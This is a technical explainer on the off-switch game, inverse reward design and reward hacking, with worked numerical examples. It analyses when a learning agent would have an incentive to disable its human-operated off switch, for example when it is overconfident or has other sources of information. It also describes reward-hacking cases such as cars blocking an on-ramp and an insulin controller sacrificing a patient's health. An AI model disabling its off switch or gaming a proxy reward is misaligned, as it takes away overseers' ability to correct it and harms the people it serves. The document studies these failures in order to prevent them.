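| 0.7 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The gain from deferring is largest where acting and switching off are equally good, and it shrinks towards zero as the learner becomes confident. A learner that is 99 percent sure gains only 0.2 units by deferring. The payoffs don't account for the human's time, and if consulting her reduced the payoff by one unit, this learner would act without her.

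A learner that replaced its belief with the average value, U = 1, would gain nothing from deferring. This replacement is harmless when the learner will get no more evidence, as in the deployment phase of an apprenticeship game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that an off switch is different because the human's use of it gives the learner evidence about the reward.

With a learner that is certain of U, Δ can never be positive. If U is known to be u, and u is positive, deferring loses u whenever she wrongly presses the switch. If u is negative, deferring loses |u| whenever she wrongly lets the action proceed. In both cases

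Δ = −|u| × (the probability that she makes a mistake)

The gain is zero if the human never errs and negative if she ever does. A learner that is certain of u therefore leaves the switch alone only if she never errs, and even then it is indifferent, which is why uncertainty matters so much in the game. The published paper swaps the formulas for positive and negative u, and Hadfield-Menell's thesis corrects this.

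Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also plot Δ for a learner whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. With a perfectly rational human, adding up the losses over the negative part of the curve (or the benefits over the positive part, if μ is negative) gives

Δ = σ · n(μ/σ) − |μ| · N(−|μ|/σ)

where n is the height of the standard normal curve at a point and N is the area to the left of it. If the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2, Δ is 0.704 − 0.309, or about 0.40. Halving the standard deviation to 1 reduces Δ to about 0.08. Keeping it at 2 but raising the mean to 3 reduces Δ to about 0.06. The learner therefore has most to gain from deferring when it is very uncertain and its best guess is close to zero. The sign of the mean makes no difference. A learner that expects the action to be slightly bad gains as much from asking as one that expects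 it to be slightly good, since in one case she may rescue a good action and in the other she may stop a bad one.

### A random switch-off gives no such reason

Uncertainty about U gives the learner a reason to wait only if the switch-off also depends on U. Suppose lightning, rather than a person, may switch the learner off while it waits, with probability 0.3. In the +10/−20 example, waiting is then worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, less than the 1 unit from acting at once, so Δ is −0.3.

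A perfectly rational human would also switch this learner off 30 percent of the time, but only when U is −20, whereas 70 percent of the lightning strikes would stop an action worth +10. More generally, if the probability of a switch-off is q whatever the value of U, waiting is worth (1 − q) · E[U]. This always lies between the value of acting, E[U], and the value of switching off, 0, so waiting can't be better than both. A learner that believed its human pressed the switch at random would therefore have the same reason to disable the switch as to protect itself from lightning.

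### Deferring and the value of information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never has a negative expected value. I. J. Good proved a version of it in 1967. Someone who gets free information before choosing can still make the choice she would have made without it, so the information can't make her worse off on average. In the off-switch game, the human's decision reveals the sign of U.

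Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, explains the connection with an example of Russell's. An assistant is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. It believes the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10. If the assistant asks, there is a 60 percent chance that she approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so the assistant gains only 0.5 by asking.

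Wängberg and colleagues prove that the learner needs only the probability that U is positive, the average size of the good outcomes and of the bad ones, and the chance that the human decides correctly in each case. The shape of the learner's belief about U doesn't otherwise matter. With a perfectly rational Alice, the first hotel problem is therefore equivalent to a gamble that yields 30 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

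Neth doubts that real agents would meet the conditions of Good's theorem, which requires an agent to maximise expected value and be certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, so a real agent can only approximate it and should allow for errors. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to gather evidence, because evidence can mislead it. Good's theorem also assumes that learning uses no resources and changes nothing else, but the assistant's proposal might change what Alice wants.

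Deferring also differs from learning, because an agent that only gathers information can still book the hotel after hearing Alice refuse, whereas an agent that defers has given up that option.

This difference makes the off-switch theorem more robust than Good's, as long as the human is perfectly rational. If U is positive, deferring yields U, and if U is negative, it yields 0. For every value of U, that is at least as much as the learner would get by acting or by switching itself off, so even a very cautious agent has no reason not to defer. The learner doesn't need to update its belief correctly either, because the human's decision takes effect whatever the learner concludes from it. Neth's points about updating and caution therefore apply mainly to agents that consult a human and then make their own decision. His other objection, that the human's answer might not reflect her preferences,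 is more serious. If she can err, deferring is sometimes worse than acting, so the argument no longer holds for every value of U.

### What one press reveals

So far the learner has used the switch only to decide what to do now. It can also learn something about the reward from the press and use that information later.

If the human is perfectly rational, a press of the off switch proves that U is negative but doesn't show how negative. After Alice refuses the first hotel, the assistant should believe that the booking was worth between −40 and 0, with every value equally likely.

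A human who makes mistakes provides weaker evidence. Return to the example in which the action is bad with probability 0.3, and suppose that she makes the wrong decision 10 percent of the time, whichever outcome is true. The probability of a press is 0.9 if the action is bad and 0.1 if it is good. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the action is bad after a press is

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.27/0.34 = 0.79

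| | Probability that the action is bad | Expected value of U |
|---|---|---|
| Before she decides | 0.30 | 1 |
| After she presses | 0.79 | −13.8 |
| After she lets it proceed | 0.05 | 8.6 |

She judges actions correctly 90 percent of the time, but most of the actions she sees are good, so about one in five of her presses of the off switch would be a mistake here.

The fixed error rate is a simplification, since the exponential choice model makes serious mistakes rarer. If she wrongly stops the +10 action 10 percent of the time, the model implies a β of 0.22, and she would let the −20 action proceed about 1 percent of the time. A press would raise the learner's belief that the action is bad to 0.81 instead of 0.79. The difference is small because most of the learner's remaining doubt comes from good actions that she stops by mistake, and she makes this mistake equally often in both versions.

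### Stopping partway through a plan

A working robot carries out a long series of movements, and someone may stop it at any point. Jeon and colleagues extend the game to this case by specifying what each of the human's options stands for. If she does nothing, the learner completes its planned trajectory, ξ. If she presses the switch at time t, the learner follows the plan up to t and then stays where it is until the end of the task. Call this shortened trajectory ξ_stop. The probability that she presses at that moment is

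P(off | r) = exp(β · r(ξ_stop)) / [exp(β · r(ξ_stop)) + exp(β · r(ξ))]

If she is perfectly rational, a press becomes a constraint on the reward:

r(ξ_stop) ≥ r(ξ)

Pressing the off switch at time t is evidence that stopping then is better than finishing the plan. If the reward adds up over time, whatever happened before t counts equally in both trajectories and cancels. The press is therefore not evidence about whether the robot's earlier actions were good.

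Take the delivery robot that trades off grass squares against reaching its target. It is standing on a path. Its plan is to cross four squares of grass and reach the target, and the human presses the switch. The table gives four rewards she might have in mind and the probability of a press under each, with β = 1:

| Each grass square | Reaching the target | Plan compared with stopping | Probability of a press |
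|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +10 | +6 | 0.002 |
| −3 | +10 | −2 | 0.88 |
| 0 | −5 | −5 | 0.99 |
| −50 | +10 | −190 | 1.00 |

If the learner thought the four grass penalties were equally likely beforehand, the switch-off nearly rules out the mildest and leaves each of the other three with a probability of about one third.

The learner still can't tell which feature it had wrong, or by how much. Grass may matter more than it estimated, or she may not want the delivery at all. The plan is far worse than stopping if the reward penalises grass by 50, and only slightly worse if it penalises grass by 3, yet a press is just 1.14 times as likely in the first case. A probability can't exceed 1, so once a plan is clearly bad, making it much worse barely changes the chance of a press. The learner has to use other plans to estimate how much she dislikes grass.

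Suppose she later lets the robot reach the target by a route with no grass. That is strong evidence against the reward under which she doesn't want the delivery. If she then stops a plan to cross just one square of grass, the penalty of 3 becomes very unlikely too, because with that penalty the plan would have been worth 7 more than stopping. Together, the three decisions leave most of the probability on the penalty of 50, which no single one of them could have done.

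The learner also has to get the grounding right. Stopping is harmless for a delivery robot on a path, but not for one halfway across a road. Someone watching a robot cross the road might wait until it reached the pavement before pressing the switch. A learner that assumed stopping was equally safe everywhere would take her delay as approval of the crossing.

### Avoiding the switch without doing the task

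A switch-off doesn't show the learner what it should have done instead. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) give an example in which a supervisor stops a simulated lander whenever it descends too fast near the ground. The lander can avoid being stopped by landing gently or by staying away from the ground. An existing algorithm that optimises only for avoiding interventions learned to stay away from the ground.

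How much the learner can infer from stops depends on when the supervisor uses them. Pronovost and colleagues prove that if she stops every action that differs from the best one, only the best policy avoids being stopped. If she stops only one bad action in one situation, a great many policies avoid being stopped, and most of them may be useless. Their algorithm, which landed successfully, starts with a policy that already reflects some knowledge of the task and penalises both stops and departures from that policy. The starting policy works much like a Bayesian learner's prior, because it determines what the learner does where the stops don't show which action is best.

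A learner that loses a point each time someone stops it has an incentive to disable the switch, since that would avoid every penalty. The off-switch game creates the opposite incentive because the press itself carries no penalty. The learner's payoff depends on whether its action would be good for the human, and her press prevents it from taking a bad one.

People may also intervene for reasons that have little to do with harm. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot through three tasks and could take control when they judged it necessary. They tended to step in when the robot's progress stalled, and their action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 percent of corrections, depending on the task. These people could finish the job themselves, whereas someone with only an off switch can't, so the figures may not carry over to switch-offs. Still, the study shows that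 a learner shouldn't treat every intervention as a sign of danger. Under Jeon and colleagues' grounding, a learner could infer very little from a person switching off a stuck robot, because finishing the plan and standing still would be almost the same trajectory.

### What she reveals by not pressing

When a human watches the robot and chooses not to press the switch, that choice is also evidence about the reward. In the +10/−20 example, it lowers the probability that the action is bad from 0.30 to 0.05. In the sequential version, it is evidence that finishing the plan is better than stopping. A learner that updated only when someone pressed the switch would miss this evidence of approval and underestimate the value of its plans.

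Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, build a learning method on this idea. They ask the reader to imagine a household robot moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a counter. Most people would step in. If the jar were plastic, they would be less likely to, because the consequences of a mistake would be smaller. People also act on what they expect the robot to do, since they usually have to intervene before they see its next movement. In the resulting model, a person who would herself take action a in state s intervenes with probability

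N(Q(s, a) − Q̂(s) − c)

where Q(s, a) is the reward to be expected from then on after her action, Q̂(s) is the average reward she expects after the robot's, and c is the effort of intervening. N is again the area under the normal curve.

The effort c of intervening determines how much the human's inaction reveals. If intervening is easy, leaving the robot alone suggests that it is doing about as well as she would. If intervening is hard, she may tolerate quite bad behaviour, so the learner can conclude only that nothing terrible was about to happen.

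Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the method on four simulated tasks, with interventions in fewer than 30 percent of time steps. After 15 attempts at each task, it outperformed the existing methods or tied with the best of them. However, the simulated humans followed the same intervention model that the learner assumed, which gave the method an advantage it might not have with real people.

A learner can also draw too strong a conclusion from inaction. In the +10/−20 example, if it counted two seconds without a press as two independent decisions, the probability that the action is bad would fall from 0.30 to about 0.005. But if the human had left the room, she would not have pressed the switch in either second, whatever the robot was doing. The learner needs some evidence that she is watching before it treats her inaction as approval.

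### The cost of too much uncertainty

Uncertainty makes a learner more willing to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the effect of adding more of it by simulating a designer who programs a learner for a customer she has never met. The designer knows how U varies across customers, and each customer gives the learner a noisy estimate of her own U. The designer can make the learner more uncertain by having it treat these estimates as noisier than they are.

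On average, customers did best when the learner was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. Beyond that point, more uncertainty increased Δ but reduced the value customers received. The reduction was sharper when the learner had more actions to choose from.

With a perfectly rational human and only one possible action, extra uncertainty would do no damage, because deferring is already the best choice. It becomes costly when the learner has to decide what to propose. Suppose there are several errands a robot could run. One is worth 10 to the customer and each of the others is worth −1. She gives a hint that identifies the right errand 80 percent of the time. The robot can propose one errand, and she then approves or refuses it without error. A robot programmed to distrust her hint picks an errand at random:

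| | Value to the customer | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the hint | 8 | 0.2 |
| Ignores it, with 2 errands | 5 | 0.5 |
| Ignores it, with 10 errands | 1 | 0.9 |

The robot that ignores the hint has a stronger incentive to leave the switch alone, but with ten errands it is almost useless, because she stops it nine times out of ten. So a high Δ is not in itself a sign of a good design, since it may only mean that the robot doesn't know what to do.

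Too little uncertainty is also harmful. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.7 that an action is worth +10 and 0.3 that it is worth −20, but the designer has made the learner 99 percent sure that the action is good. Deferring would raise the expected reward by 6 units, but the learner calculates a gain of only 0.2, so it would act at once if waiting reduced the reward by half a unit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should represent the uncertainty accurately, since an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. This is hard because the designer must know how reliable the evidence is.

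### When the learner has other ways to find out

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the learner's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this as an important limitation. If the learner had other sources, it might disable its switch, consult them, and then decide for itself whether to act. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which examines human override as a cost in an agent's planning, concludes that the agent's incentive to defer therefore depends on what other information it can get.

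If the human is perfectly rational and knows U, no other source of information can improve on deferring. In the +10/−20 example, deferring is worth 7, and so is a test that reveals U exactly, because both lead to the right decision every time. The learner would be indifferent between them, and any penalty for disabling the switch, however small, would make it defer.

This changes if she makes mistakes 10 percent of the time. Deferring is then worth 5.7. The learner could improve on this by running the test first and proposing the action only if it is good. That would be worth 6.3, since she would still stop one good action in ten. If the learner disabled the switch and then ran the test, it would get the full 7.

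## Inferring the true reward from a proxy reward

A designer usually writes a reward function with particular situations in mind, watches how the agent behaves in them, and adjusts the weights until she is satisfied. The resulting weights are good evidence of what she wants in those situations, but they may be useless in ones she never considered. In inverse reward design, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the learner treat this proxy reward as an observation about the true reward and interpret it in light of the training environment.

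A proxy reward can be worth writing even if the learner won't take it literally. Hadfield-Menell argues in his thesis that a proxy is often the easiest way to convey good behaviour. It lets the designer indicate behaviour that she couldn't produce herself. For example, nobody could teach a robot arm with seven joints by controlling its motors directly, so people give it a series of waypoints and let the software work out the movements in between. The waypoints are in effect a reward function that changes over time.

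### What a proxy is evidence of

The model starts from the reward design problem, which Satinder Singh and colleagues formulated in 2010. Given a true reward, an environment and an agent, the designer must choose the proxy that leads the agent to the behaviour she values most. Singh and colleagues considered agents with limited abilities, which may do better with a proxy that differs from the designer's real goal. In inverse reward design, the designer is the one with limited abilities, and the learner infers the true reward from the proxy she chose.

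The central assumption is that she is more likely to write a proxy if optimising it in the training environment earns a high true reward. This is the exponential choice model again. The option set contains every proxy she might have written, and each proxy stands for the behaviour it produces in training. If φ̃ is the list of average feature totals for that behaviour, the likelihood is

P(θ̃ | θ) = exp(β · θᵀφ̃) / Z(θ)

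The normalising constant Z(θ) is the sum of exp(β · θᵀφ̃′) over every proxy θ̃′ in the option set, where φ̃′ are the feature totals that θ̃′ would produce. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is

P(θ | θ̃) ∝ P(θ) · exp(β · θᵀφ̃) / Z(θ)

The designer's weights affect this posterior only through φ̃, so two proxies that produce the same behaviour in training give the learner the same posterior, however much their weights differ.

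Suppose a designer is programming the delivery robot. Each step costs 1, and on the training map a shortcut across two squares of grass saves four steps. Her true weight on a square of grass is −1, −3 or −5, with equal prior probability, and she could write any of those weights in the proxy. She writes −3. A robot that always takes the best route then goes round the grass. It would do the same with −5, and only −1 would send it across. With β = 1, the learner reasons as follows:

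| True weight on grass | Crossing, compared with going round | Probability that she writes −3 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +2 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| −5 | −6 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The learner ends up slightly more confident in −5 than in −3, the weight the designer wrote. She would want the robot to go round under either weight, and writing −3 achieves that. Writing −3 would have been a mistake if the true weight were −1, because she would then have wanted the robot to cross.

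Now the robot reaches a lawn where crossing two squares saves eight steps. Crossing is better by 2 if the true weight is −3 and worse by 2 if it is −5. A literal learner crosses, while one that uses inverse reward design calculates a 46 percent chance that crossing is a mistake.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this reasoning to how people interpret one another's words. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said it.

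### Why the calculation is expensive

In the grass example, all the information comes from the normalising constant, Z(θ). Going round touches no grass, so it earns the same reward under all three weights and exp(β · θᵀφ̃) is the same for each. The weights differ only in how good the alternative proxies would have been, which is captured in Z(θ). A learner that left out Z(θ) would not update its beliefs.

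To calculate Z(θ), however, the learner must find the feature totals for every possible proxy by solving the planning problem in the training environment once per proxy. This is easy with three proxies, but ten features with ten possible weights each give ten billion proxies. If the weights can take any value, the sum becomes an integral, which the learner can only approximate.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One draws a random sample of proxies, plans once for each, and stores the feature totals φᵢ. The learner can reuse these totals for every candidate θ. It also adds a term for φ_θ, the feature totals of the best behaviour under θ itself, so each new candidate costs one more planning run:

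Ẑ(θ) = exp(β · θᵀφ_θ) + Σ exp(β · θᵀφᵢ)

(The 2017 paper omits the exponential from the first term, an error corrected in Hadfield-Menell's thesis.) The extra term improved the results, probably because the largest term dominates a sum of exponentials and no behaviour gives a larger term than the one that is best for θ. Suppose the sample in the grass example contained −3 and −5 but missed −1. Without the extra term, the learner would not account for any proxy that could send the robot across the grass, and the probability it assigns to −1 would stay at 0.33. With the extra term, that probability falls to 0.14, close to the exact answer of 0.10.

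The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over trajectories:

Ẑ(θ) = (Σ exp(θᵀφ(ξ)))^β

The resulting posterior is the one that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning would give after β demonstrations with average feature totals φ̃. The learner computes how the proxy would make it behave in training, then updates as if the designer had demonstrated this behaviour β times. A larger β means the learner assumes the designer is more likely to write good rewards.

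With β = 1, this method assigns probabilities of 0.06, 0.44 and 0.50 to the three grass weights, which is close to the exact posterior. With β = 20, it puts 92 percent on −5, while the exact posterior is split evenly between −3 and −5. The method assumes a noisy demonstrator, who would cross the grass in about 12 percent of runs if her true weight were −3. Twenty runs without a crossing therefore suggest that she dislikes grass more than that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce this mismatch by assuming that the designer expects the robot to be noisy too, so the imagined demonstrations include some crossings.

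### Lava that nobody planned for

The method matters most for features that never occur in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an engineer, Alice, who expects her robot to meet only grass and dirt, but the deployed robot comes to a patch of lava. Every trajectory in the training environment has a lava count of zero, so the weight on lava can't affect how well any proxy would have performed there. The likelihood therefore doesn't depend on this weight, and the posterior on it equals the prior.

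Say the prior gives lava a weight of −10, 0 or +10 with equal probability, independently of the other weights, and that a shortcut over one lava cell saves 2.

| Weight on lava | Shortcut, compared with going round |
|---|---|
| −10 | −8 |
| 0 | +2 |
| +10 | +12 |

If Alice's proxy gives lava a weight of zero because she never thought about lava, a literal learner crosses it to gain 2. A learner that maximises expected reward under the posterior also crosses, because the average of −8, 2 and 12 is 2. As in the paperclip game, planning for the expected reward amounts to planning with the average weights, so this learner's uncertainty about the weights does not affect its plan.

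A learner that plans for the worst case compares −8 for crossing with 0 for going round, and goes round. It would cross only if the shortcut saved more than 10. It would also go round if the unfamiliar cell were gold, because its beliefs about gold would be the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation with the example of a giant pot of gold that the robot avoids.

If the prior is right, worst-case planning earns the designer 2 units less on average at each such shortcut. It is a good policy only if she minds a loss more than she values an equal gain, or if the prior is too optimistic. The prior is quite likely to be too optimistic, since a symmetric prior is often chosen for convenience. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 for −10, 0 and +10, the average value of crossing would be −0.5, and the learner that maximises expected reward would also go round. Because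 training provides no evidence about lava, the choice of prior largely determines what the robot does when it gets there.

There are also policies between the average and the worst case. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes planning that favours actions whose reward varies little across the posterior. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives an adjusted reward for language models that are uncertain about what people prefer. Its pessimistic form is

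r̃ = −τ · log E[exp(−r/τ)]

where the average is over the possible rewards, and τ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. For a very large τ, r̃ is the average reward, and as τ approaches zero it becomes the worst case. In the lava example, the shortcut is worth 1.7 at τ = 100, −1.1 at τ = 10 and −6.9 at τ = 1, so the robot stops taking it when τ falls below about 16. The formula makes the degree of caution adjustable, but it can't distinguish lava from gold either.

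Only more information can do that. If the robot could propose the shortcut and wait, as in the off-switch game, a perfectly rational human would stop it only when the weight was −10. Proposing would then be worth 4.7 on average, compared with 2 for crossing at once and 0 for going round. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise expect follow-up questions to the designer to be key to handling misspecified rewards.

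### Why worst-case planning needs a reference point

In the lava example, the learner measured every reward relative to going round. If it had measured them relative to crossing instead, crossing would be worth 0 and going round would be worth +8, −2 or −12. Because the worst case for going round would then be −12, the learner would cross the lava, even with the same beliefs.

Subtracting a constant from the reward of both options doesn't change which one a learner that maximises expected reward prefers. It can change a worst-case planner's choice, because the amount subtracted can be different under each candidate reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if one of two options has all its features set to zero, the worst-case planner picks it unless every candidate reward favours the other. The zero point of a feature is usually arbitrary, so it shouldn't determine choices such as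 whether a robot drives into lava.

The posterior can't settle the matter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that shifting all the features in the training environment by a constant leaves the posterior unchanged. Each sampled set of weights θᵢ is therefore informative about differences in reward but not about absolute levels. Hadfield-Menell explains that with perfect inference these ambiguities would cancel out, but with a limited sample they often won't. The planner therefore subtracts an adjustment cᵢ from each sampled reward before it compares them:

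maximise over ξ the minimum over i of [θᵢᵀφ(ξ) − cᵢ]

They tested three choices of cᵢ:

- The reward of the initial state. A robot that is very unsure of its rewards then tends to stay where it is.
- The reward of the average behaviour in training, θᵢᵀφ̃. When in doubt, the robot tries to reproduce the feature totals it would have seen there.
- The logarithm of the sum of exp(θᵢᵀφ(ξ)) over all trajectories. This favours trajectories that compare well with the alternatives under every candidate reward.

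The training behaviour worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because the test maps resembled the training maps, so the robot could usually find a route like the ones it already knew. They expect the best choice to depend on the situation.

The planner can also take the worst case in two ways, by finding the single θᵢ that is worst for the whole trajectory or by finding the worst θᵢ separately at each step. The stepwise version is more pessimistic, since it may combine dangers that couldn't all be real at once, but it was substantially more robust in the tests, probably because the learner works with a limited sample of weights. Suppose a route crosses three unfamiliar terrains, each with a one in three chance of being dangerous, and the learner has drawn ten samples. The probability that at least one sample makes all three terrains dangerous is 31 percent. The stepwise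 version only requires each terrain to be dangerous in at least one sample, which has a probability of 95 percent.

### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested these methods in Lavaland, a grid on which a robot moves in four directions towards a target. The true reward favours reaching the target quickly, staying off grass and avoiding lava. Apart from targets, the training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test maps were 66.5 percent dirt, 28.5 percent grass and 5 percent lava. Neighbouring cells tended to match, so terrain formed patches. The researchers compared a robot that optimised the proxy literally with robots that used each approximation of the posterior and planned for the worst case. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava.

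Two versions of the experiment gave the robot a clean signal for each terrain. The first version tested for side effects. The robot had a feature for lava, but lava never appeared in training, so the weight on that feature was uncertain.

The second version modelled reward hacking with two sensors, each of which reported whether a cell was grass, dirt or target. The sensors always agreed in training, and the proxy used only the first. On the test maps, one sensor reported lava as target and the other reported it as grass. The literal robot might head for a lava cell if it was closer than the real target. The learner that used inverse reward design accounted for the fact that a proxy based on the second sensor would have produced the same training behaviour, so it went to a target that both sensors agreed on. The boat in CoastRunners faced a similar disagreement between finishing position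 and points.

In both versions, agents using inverse reward design with worst-case planning entered lava much less often than agents that optimised the proxy reward literally. The same inference method reduced both kinds of failure, although the designer had anticipated neither.

A real robot is unlikely to have a feature for a terrain nobody thought of, so in two harder versions the robot saw only 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a normal distribution whose mean and spread depended on the terrain. The designer intended rewards of +1 for target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgot that lava might exist.

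One proxy was a linear formula, fitted to 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains, that predicted the reward from the 50 numbers. Its output for a lava cell was arbitrary. But many other sets of 50 weights would have produced similar behaviour on dirt and grass, and some of them implied a heavy penalty for lava. The robot that planned for the worst case therefore avoided lava, even though it had no concept of lava. The results were similar to those with clean signals.

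The other way was to train a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target and then reward the labels. Every method did much worse with this proxy. The classifier had to give each lava cell one of its three labels, and a single lava cell mislabelled as a target was enough to attract the literal robot. On a map with five lava cells, each with a 10 percent chance of being mislabelled as a target, at least one would be mislabelled 41 percent of the time.

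Inverse reward design also had difficulty because the learner was looking for a linear reward, but the classifier's labels are not a linear function of the 50 numbers. The learner had to find weights that reproduced the training behaviour and also work out how uncertain those weights were. Finding such weights was much easier with the linear proxy.

These results show that the posterior can represent the right uncertainty, but they don't fully test whether the robot is useful. The measure counted only entries into lava, so a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly. Every unfamiliar terrain was harmful, so the robot never missed anything good by being cautious. No human wrote any of the proxies, and in the versions with clean signals, the researchers chose them at random.

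### What the learner takes for granted

According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the learner has to know in advance the proxy, the set of proxies the designer could have chosen, and the planner that turns a proxy into behaviour. The learner also has to know the training environment. If it wrongly believed that Alice had tested her robot around lava, it would conclude that she didn't mind the robot crossing lava.

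Hadfield-Menell and colleagues name three other limits. The rewards are linear in the features, so the method can't be expected to work when no linear reward comes close to the true one. Inference requires solving planning problems repeatedly, which is a bottleneck in complex environments. Finally, the simple error model treats the designer's mistakes as independent and random, but a designer who systematically forgets maintenance costs, for example, would leave them out of every proxy she wrote. This matters for *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), which combines proxies written for different environments and assumes that each depends only on the true reward and its own environment.

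In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) point out that inverse reward design assumes a proxy works well in training, and that none of their test problems satisfies this assumption. In one, the designer wants traffic to flow and rewards a high average speed, but automated cars learn to block the on-ramp so that no other vehicles can merge onto the motorway. In another, a reward for managing a pandemic omits the political cost of lockdowns, and the agent keeps strict rules in place even when infections are low. A third rewards an insulin controller for keeping treatment costs down, and the controller sacrifices the patient's health.

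In these cases, the proxy fails even in the environment it was meant for. A learner that trusted the designer's choice would treat the blocked on-ramp as evidence that she wanted it blocked. Inverse reward design could allow for such failures with a low β, but it would then learn little from the proxy about anything else.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add a correction to the proxy reward. Their algorithm trains an agent on the current reward and compares its trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human drivers. A person indicates which trajectory in each pair is better. If the original proxy ranks the pair the same way, the algorithm tries to leave the reward unchanged. If not, it favours lowering the reward of the worse trajectory, on the theory that most harmful proxies give bad behaviour too much reward.

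After two rounds of corrections, the method outperformed every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, in three of four environments. It matched the best alternative in the fourth, traffic control. The preferences were simulated using the true reward, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work with real people. The results suggest that a bad proxy can still reflect much of what the designer wants, with its errors concentrated in relatively few situations.

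### Caution without a prior

Inverse reward design needs a prior over true rewards, and the lava example shows how much can depend on it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses no prior and assumes only that the proxy and the true reward have some positive correlation, c, across the situations that a reference policy visits. Its algorithm looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance over every reward that has correlation c with the proxy.

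With the proxy rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, the algorithm maximises

c · J − √(1 − c²) · √(χ² − J²)

Here J is the new policy's average proxy reward, and χ² measures how much the situations it visits differ from those the reference policy visits. The expression is a lower bound on how much the new policy improves the true reward, measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. Suppose a policy has J = 2 and χ² = 8. If c is 0.9, the bound is 0.93, so the policy is sure to improve the true reward. If c is 0.4, the bound is −1.03, so the policy could lower it.

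In states the reference policy never visits, the correlation places no limit on the true reward, which could be arbitrarily bad. This resembles the treatment of lava in inverse reward design, except that the designer doesn't have to specify how bad an unknown terrain might be. The learner may become too cautious as a result. To reduce this caution, Liu and colleagues offer a version that considers only linear rewards in known features, but its advantage shrank when the true reward included features missing from training.

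They tested the method in five environments, including traffic, pandemic and insulin problems like those above. It performed better in the worst case than an earlier method that simply penalises departures from the reference policy, and it remained competitive on the true reward. But the designer still has to choose c without a principled way to do so. The researchers tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case performance. The chosen value ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin.

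Prompts to language models have the same gap between the written goal and the intended one. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a user's prompt as a lossy version of her intent. The prompt leaves out the constraints she took for granted and the alternatives she had already rejected, so an agent can follow it exactly and still violate her intent.

### How much information a safe proxy needs

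One response to all these failures is to write a better proxy, but Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that this would take an impractical amount of information for a sufficiently capable agent. Their agent knows its environment perfectly and maximises a fixed reward r̂ for outcomes, while the designer's true reward is r*.

Their definition of catastrophe depends on two baselines. The first is the expected true reward of a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A robot that moves at random, for example, will probably fall over and do little harm. The second, V̄, is the expected true reward from an agent that expertly maximises a reward unrelated to the designer's. They consider cases where V̄ is much lower than the first baseline, because such an agent would reshape the world for no purpose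 the designer cares about. A catastrophe is an expected true reward below some threshold V† between the two baselines. The definition therefore covers any large enough shortfall, whether or not people would call it a disaster.

The main theorem gives the minimum information that r̂ must carry about r* to keep performance at or above the threshold:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

In this formula, σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises an unrelated one. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probabilities are. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest of these chances. If p is small, any single good outcome the designer describes will probably be unattainable, so she needs to describe a long list of alternatives.

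The theorem is conditional, and the size of the bound depends heavily on the values chosen. With V† = 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.01 and p equal to one in a million, the bound is 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is hardly prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues reach much larger figures by supposing that specifying a single safe outcome might take terabytes and that the designer would need millions or billions of them. For D alone to reach a terabyte with the same threshold, V̄ + σ̄/2 would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. The paper argues informally that real problems are like this but doesn't prove it.

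The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. A second theorem relaxes this by grouping outcomes into clusters, within which all outcomes share a reward. The designer then needs to describe clusters, and p becomes the chance of attaining the easiest cluster. Marklund and colleagues argue that this would hardly help, but their calculation assumes that whenever one outcome in a cluster is attainable, so are all the others. In practice, a broad category of good outcomes should be much easier to reach than any particular member of it.

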